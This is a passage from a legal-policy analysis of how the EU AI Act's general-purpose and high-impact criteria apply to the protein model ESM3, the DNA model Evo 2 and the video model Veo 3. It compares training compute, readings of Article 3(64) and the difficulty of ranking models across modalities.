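The result of three in ten also shows how unreliable a single-capability test could be. Suppose the Commission requires a specialist to succeed in at least three of ten attempts. A specialist with a true success rate of 30% would fail about 38% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of only 10% would pass about 7% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors, but long simulated attacks are presumably expensive to run. An overall score is less affected because errors on different tests partly cancel out.

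### The argument about ESM3

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hayes, Rao and colleagues turned proteins' sequence, structure and function into three sets of tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2024). A user can enter the known or desired features of a protein, and ESM3 generates the rest.

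Qureshi and colleagues want the providers of such models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, that no experiment has confirmed them, and that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

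The first part of their legal argument is that the Act is ambiguous about protein models. ESM3 can clearly be built into many downstream products, and even its smallest version exceeds the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. It can also generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label protein functions and refine designs step by step. But recital 99 gives only text, audio, images and video as examples, and the Act doesn't settle whether generality within one domain is enough.

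They then argue that the Commission resolved this ambiguity by requiring that a model generate language, or images or video from text, which excludes biological models. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

Article 3(63) requires distinct tasks but does not require them to belong to different subjects, and the recitals do not add such a condition. The Guidelines make it less likely that ESM3 would be classified as a general-purpose AI model, but they do not rule it out, because a model that misses the indicative criterion can still qualify if it "exceptionally" has generality.

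Their argument from the Commission's music example is also weak. They infer that a model with no human language at all "plainly cannot" qualify because the Commission excludes a model that generates song lyrics. But the Commission excludes that model because its tasks are narrow, not because its language is poor, so the example doesn't show that a model with many distinct tasks but no language would be excluded.

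Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, had already argued, more hopefully, that the AI Office could bring the largest ESM3 model within the rules just by clarifying its own guidance, either by accepting protein sequences as a language or by using the exception for generality. The law firm CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025) repeats her warning about the gap. All of them want the Act to cover these models, so Hopkins disagrees with Qureshi and colleagues mainly about how far the Guidelines allow this.

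### Which ESM3?

Qureshi and colleagues' argument has a factual problem. They choose the smallest of EvolutionaryScale's three ESM3 models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. They state that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", which has 98 billion parameters.

The small model must have used far less. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 771 billion tokens of training data. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data, so the developers would have needed about 15 passes to reach 10^23. The same formula implies a little over two passes for the large model. Two or three passes would put the small model between 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. These figures are rough, but rounding can't explain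 a gap this wide.

So the open model fails both parts of the Commission's criterion, while the large model fails only the part about language. The open model is also a weaker example of a dangerous model because, according to its model card, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from its training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that all three sizes of ESM3 have the same core functions. But Hayes and colleagues found that the larger models were better at the hardest prompts, especially after further training to follow prompts more closely. A case for regulation can't combine the large model's compute and frontier results with the small model's easy access. Qureshi and colleagues themselves report that EvolutionaryScale keeps the large model behind an interface with safety filters.

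This does not defeat their legal argument, since they could make it about the large model alone.

### Is breadth across proteins enough?

Hopkins first suggests counting protein sequences as language. She points out that the indicative criterion does not specify human language, and that "natural language" appears only in an example. But the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Protein sequences communicate only metaphorically, and Qureshi and colleagues reasonably infer from the Commission's reference to speech that it meant human language.

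The Commission's chess example is an even bigger difficulty. Players record chess games in letters and numbers, and a model can generate that notation much as ESM3 generates amino acids, which biologists also write as letters. If every meaningful sequence of symbols were a language, a chess model would meet the indicative criterion, but the Commission says it does not.

The exception for generality is a better route, and Hopkins gives two reasons to use it. One is that developers can combine biological models, so that one model's output becomes another's input. This mostly shows that ESM3 fits into many downstream systems, which is a separate condition in Article 3(63) and doesn't require performing many tasks. Her other reason, that ESM3 can work across sequence, structure and function, is more relevant because it concerns what the model itself can do.

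The published results support it. On a standard test of structure prediction, the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3 scored 0.895, against 0.865 for ESMFold, a model made for that task. Hayes and colleagues also asked ESM3 to shorten a digestive enzyme from 223 amino acids to 150 while keeping the part that does the chemical work, and it succeeded according to their computer checks. Biohub's *ESM3* describes laboratory tests of two sets of 96 designs for a glowing protein. One was about as bright as natural versions, although it differed from the closest known protein at 96 of its 229 positions.

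A model's training method doesn't settle how many tasks it performs. ESM3 only fills in missing tokens, but chatbots only predict tokens and still perform many tasks. Predicting a known protein's shape and designing a new glowing protein require different things from ESM3, and users can combine instructions in ways its developers did not plan. ESM3 also accepts keywords describing protein functions, so Qureshi and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say it receives no human language at any stage.

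The objection about subject matter is stronger. All these tasks concern proteins, and a user can't ask ESM3 to explain its answer or write a letter. The Commission could say that "significant generality" means more than versatility with one kind of object. Neither view is clearly wrong. The most sensible test for other models seems to be whether their tasks differ in what they require and whether the model can take new instructions. The large ESM3 narrowly passes that test. A cautious provider should still not expect the Commission to agree, because the word "exceptionally" already weighs against ESM3.

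### High-impact capabilities in biology

The large ESM3 was trained with about a ninth of the compute that triggers the presumption. If it is general-purpose, the comparison in Article 3(64) therefore determines whether it has high-impact capabilities.

Qureshi and colleagues turn almost immediately to designation, but on the single-capability reading the Commission might not need it. The leading general-purpose models are mainly language models, and ESM3 is presumably much better than they are at designing proteins. ESM3 would then exceed their capabilities in one domain and be in the class automatically.

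The word "recorded" complicates this, because if nobody has given the leading language models the protein tests that ESM3 took, there is no recorded protein capability for ESM3 to match or exceed. A supporter of the single-capability reading could treat the missing result as zero, but then any odd skill that nobody had tested in a leading model would be enough for a high-impact finding. Testing the leading models first would be better. They might do reasonably well, perhaps by running protein software as a tool, and the Commission would then have to decide whether a result obtained that way counts as the model's own capability.

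On the overall-score reading, ESM3 clearly falls short because the tests can't be run on it. The modality-by-modality reading more sensibly compares it with other general-purpose biology models, but there may be only two or three of these. Each could then be among the most advanced of its kind simply because it has hardly any competitors, regardless of its absolute capabilities.

The group also changes quickly. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* claims a new state of the art for a later family of protein models with at most 6 billion parameters. The claim rests on a test of predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, not on protein design, so ESM3 may still lead on other tasks. Even so, the result shows that a much smaller model can take the lead in part of the field, and that parameter count is a poor guide to which models lead in biology.

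For designation, Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could treat ESM3 as general-purpose directly under Article 3(63). They would also like it to revise the Guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a domain. A decision on ESM3 alone could come quickly, while revised Guidelines would also let other developers know what to expect. Proving equivalence may be harder, because ratings that their own authors call subjective are weak evidence for a decision that a provider can challenge in court.

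### Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has a stronger claim to breadth than ESM3 in some ways and a weaker one in others. Brixi and colleagues trained its larger, 40-billion-parameter version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. They report training compute of 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the figure for the large ESM3 and less than a quarter of the presumption threshold.

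The model's developers emphasise "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". The model can estimate the effect of a mutation without being trained to do so. It calculates the probability of the original and mutated sequences, and a large drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. This works for DNA, RNA and proteins, in both humans and bacteria, whereas ESM3 handles only proteins.

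But people can give Evo 2 instructions only as DNA. For several of its best results, the researchers built a second, smaller model on top of it, for example to classify mutations linked to breast cancer. To design DNA with particular properties, they used two other models to choose among its proposals. It is debatable whether Evo 2 performs those tasks or is only a useful part of systems that do. Article 3(63) treats usefulness to other systems as a separate requirement, so the Commission should not also count it as evidence that Evo 2 can perform the tasks itself.

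There are also doubts about whether genomic language models perform "competently". These models are new, and *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* notes that researchers had mostly checked whether Evo 2's generated genomes looked statistically like real ones. At that time, nobody had made one in a laboratory to see whether it worked. Some tests may also have measured how well the model remembered its training data. This criticism applies to generating genomes and much less to predicting mutations, where researchers could compare the model's estimates with experiments.

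Evo 2 might also fall outside the Act because, as Hopkins notes, the Act exempts models developed only for scientific research. She thinks the large ESM3 does not qualify for that exemption because it has commercial uses. The Arc Institute is a research organisation, but it released Evo 2 under an open-source licence that lets companies build on it, so it is debatable whether research was the model's "sole" purpose.

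Evo 2 is in much the same position as ESM3 under the readings of Article 3(64), but the case for a high-impact finding is weaker if only dangerous capabilities count. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and in their tests it did no better than chance at generating proteins from human viruses. They warn that further training might undo this protection, so the result may not hold for modified versions of the released model.

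Reach would give the Commission the most evidence for designation. *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's account of the model's first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads on Hugging Face. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The download count does not establish that Evo 2 meets this threshold, because one laboratory can download a model many times, many of the laboratories are outside Europe, and nobody has to register as a business to download it.

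Compute may soon matter more in classifying biology models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 (plausible range 2.0 to 6.0). If compute grew at the central rate from the level of Evo 2 in early 2025, a biology model would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months. At the lowest rate, it would take a little over two years. If the trend has held, the first such model is due about now. But the presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so passing the threshold would not settle whether breadth within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose.

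### Veo 3 and untrained visual tasks

Google's Veo 3, a text-to-video model from 2025, passes the first step more easily than either biology model because the Commission's criterion expressly includes models that generate video from text. Google does not appear to have published how much compute it used to train Veo 3, but a leading video generator very probably exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence against the view that making videos is only one task. It found that Veo 3 could do many things nobody had explicitly trained it to do, such as picking out the objects in a picture, finding edges, editing images and simulating the use of tools. The model could also solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles. It gives its answer as a video, so the solution to a maze might be a clip in which a dot moves to the exit.

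They compare this with how language models developed from single-task tools into general ones, and think video models may become generalists in vision. The results are relevant to the Act because the ability to do tasks a model wasn't trained for is one of the better signs of generality. Other researchers have found something similar with medical images. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes work in which video models outlined organs in CT scans and predicted later scans, but notes that researchers have rarely explored reasoning with video generators.

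The evidence of visual reasoning calls for some caution because Wiedemer and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Veo 3, and describe the reasoning as an early form. Article 3(63) requires competence, and solving a maze some of the time may not qualify. Still, Veo 3 does not need these extra tasks to meet the Commission's criterion. They mainly make it harder for Google to argue that the model is an exception because it lacks generality.

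Only Google knows how much compute was used to train Veo 3, so it is uncertain whether the compute presumption applies. If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Google would have a strong case for rebutting the presumption under the overall-score reading. Under the modality-by-modality reading, it would have to show that Veo 3 is well behind other video models. If the total is below 10^25 FLOP, the same comparison decides whether the model has high-impact capabilities, but Google has to make it without the presumption.

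The single-capability reading probably covers any leading video model, because most of the leading language models can't generate video. It is less clear whether the version limited to dangerous capabilities does too. Convincing fake footage can help people mislead voters, and harmful manipulation is one of the risks in the Code of Practice. But making a realistic video and persuading someone are different skills, and a crude video with a clever script may do more damage than a polished one.

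### Why a text score cannot rank a video model

The score proposed for the Joint Research Centre requires answers to written questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A tester could ask Veo 3 for a video of a hand writing the answer on a blackboard. But if the writing was wrong, the tester would not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or drew the letters badly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index seems more promising, because models do not all have to take the same tests. But it can't place video models on the same scale as language models if the two groups have no tests in common. The predicted score on a test depends only on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty. Adding 20 points to the capability of every video model and to the difficulty of every video test would therefore leave every predicted score unchanged. The results would fit equally well whether the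 best video model was at 140 or at 160.

A model that takes both text and video tests could link the two groups. Suppose a multimodal model's many text results put it at 150, and it gets 50% on a video test. The test's difficulty is then about 150. With a slope of 0.1, a video model that gets 73% on the same test is ten points higher, at 160.

Now suppose the linking model's text results had put it at 130, but its video results were the same. The test's difficulty would then be 130 and the video model would be at 140, even though its own result had not changed. The video model's place on the scale would therefore depend on how good another model was at text. Using many linking models would average out some of this effect, but the placement would still depend on how text and video skills are related in those models, which tells us little about a model with no text skills.

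A separate video score would avoid this problem. It could combine tasks that have right answers, such as solving mazes and finding objects, with human ratings of how realistic the videos look. The Commission could use this score to compare video models with each other, both under the modality-by-modality reading and when it considers designation. The Commission would still have to justify the comparison group, since Article 3(64) does not mention modalities.

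### The outcomes

The three columns on the readings assume the model is general-purpose and count a missing protein or video result for the leading language models as a low score.

| Model | General-purpose? | Presumption? | Single-capability | Overall-score | Modality-by-modality | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 | Probably | No, 3.87 × 10^23 | No | No | No | Possible, but no reason for it |
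| Invented coding specialist | Yes | No, 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | Open, if "equivalent" allows a different profile |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Arguable | No, 1.07 × 10^24 | Probably | No | Perhaps, if it still leads | Only if general-purpose |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Doubtful | No, about 10^22 | Doubtful | No | Probably not | Only if general-purpose, and unlikely |
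| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Arguable, and perhaps exempt as research | No, 2.25 × 10^24 | Probably | No | Perhaps | Only if general-purpose and not exempt |
| Veo 3 | Very probably | Unknown | Probably, if it still leads in video | No | Yes, if it still leads in video | Open |
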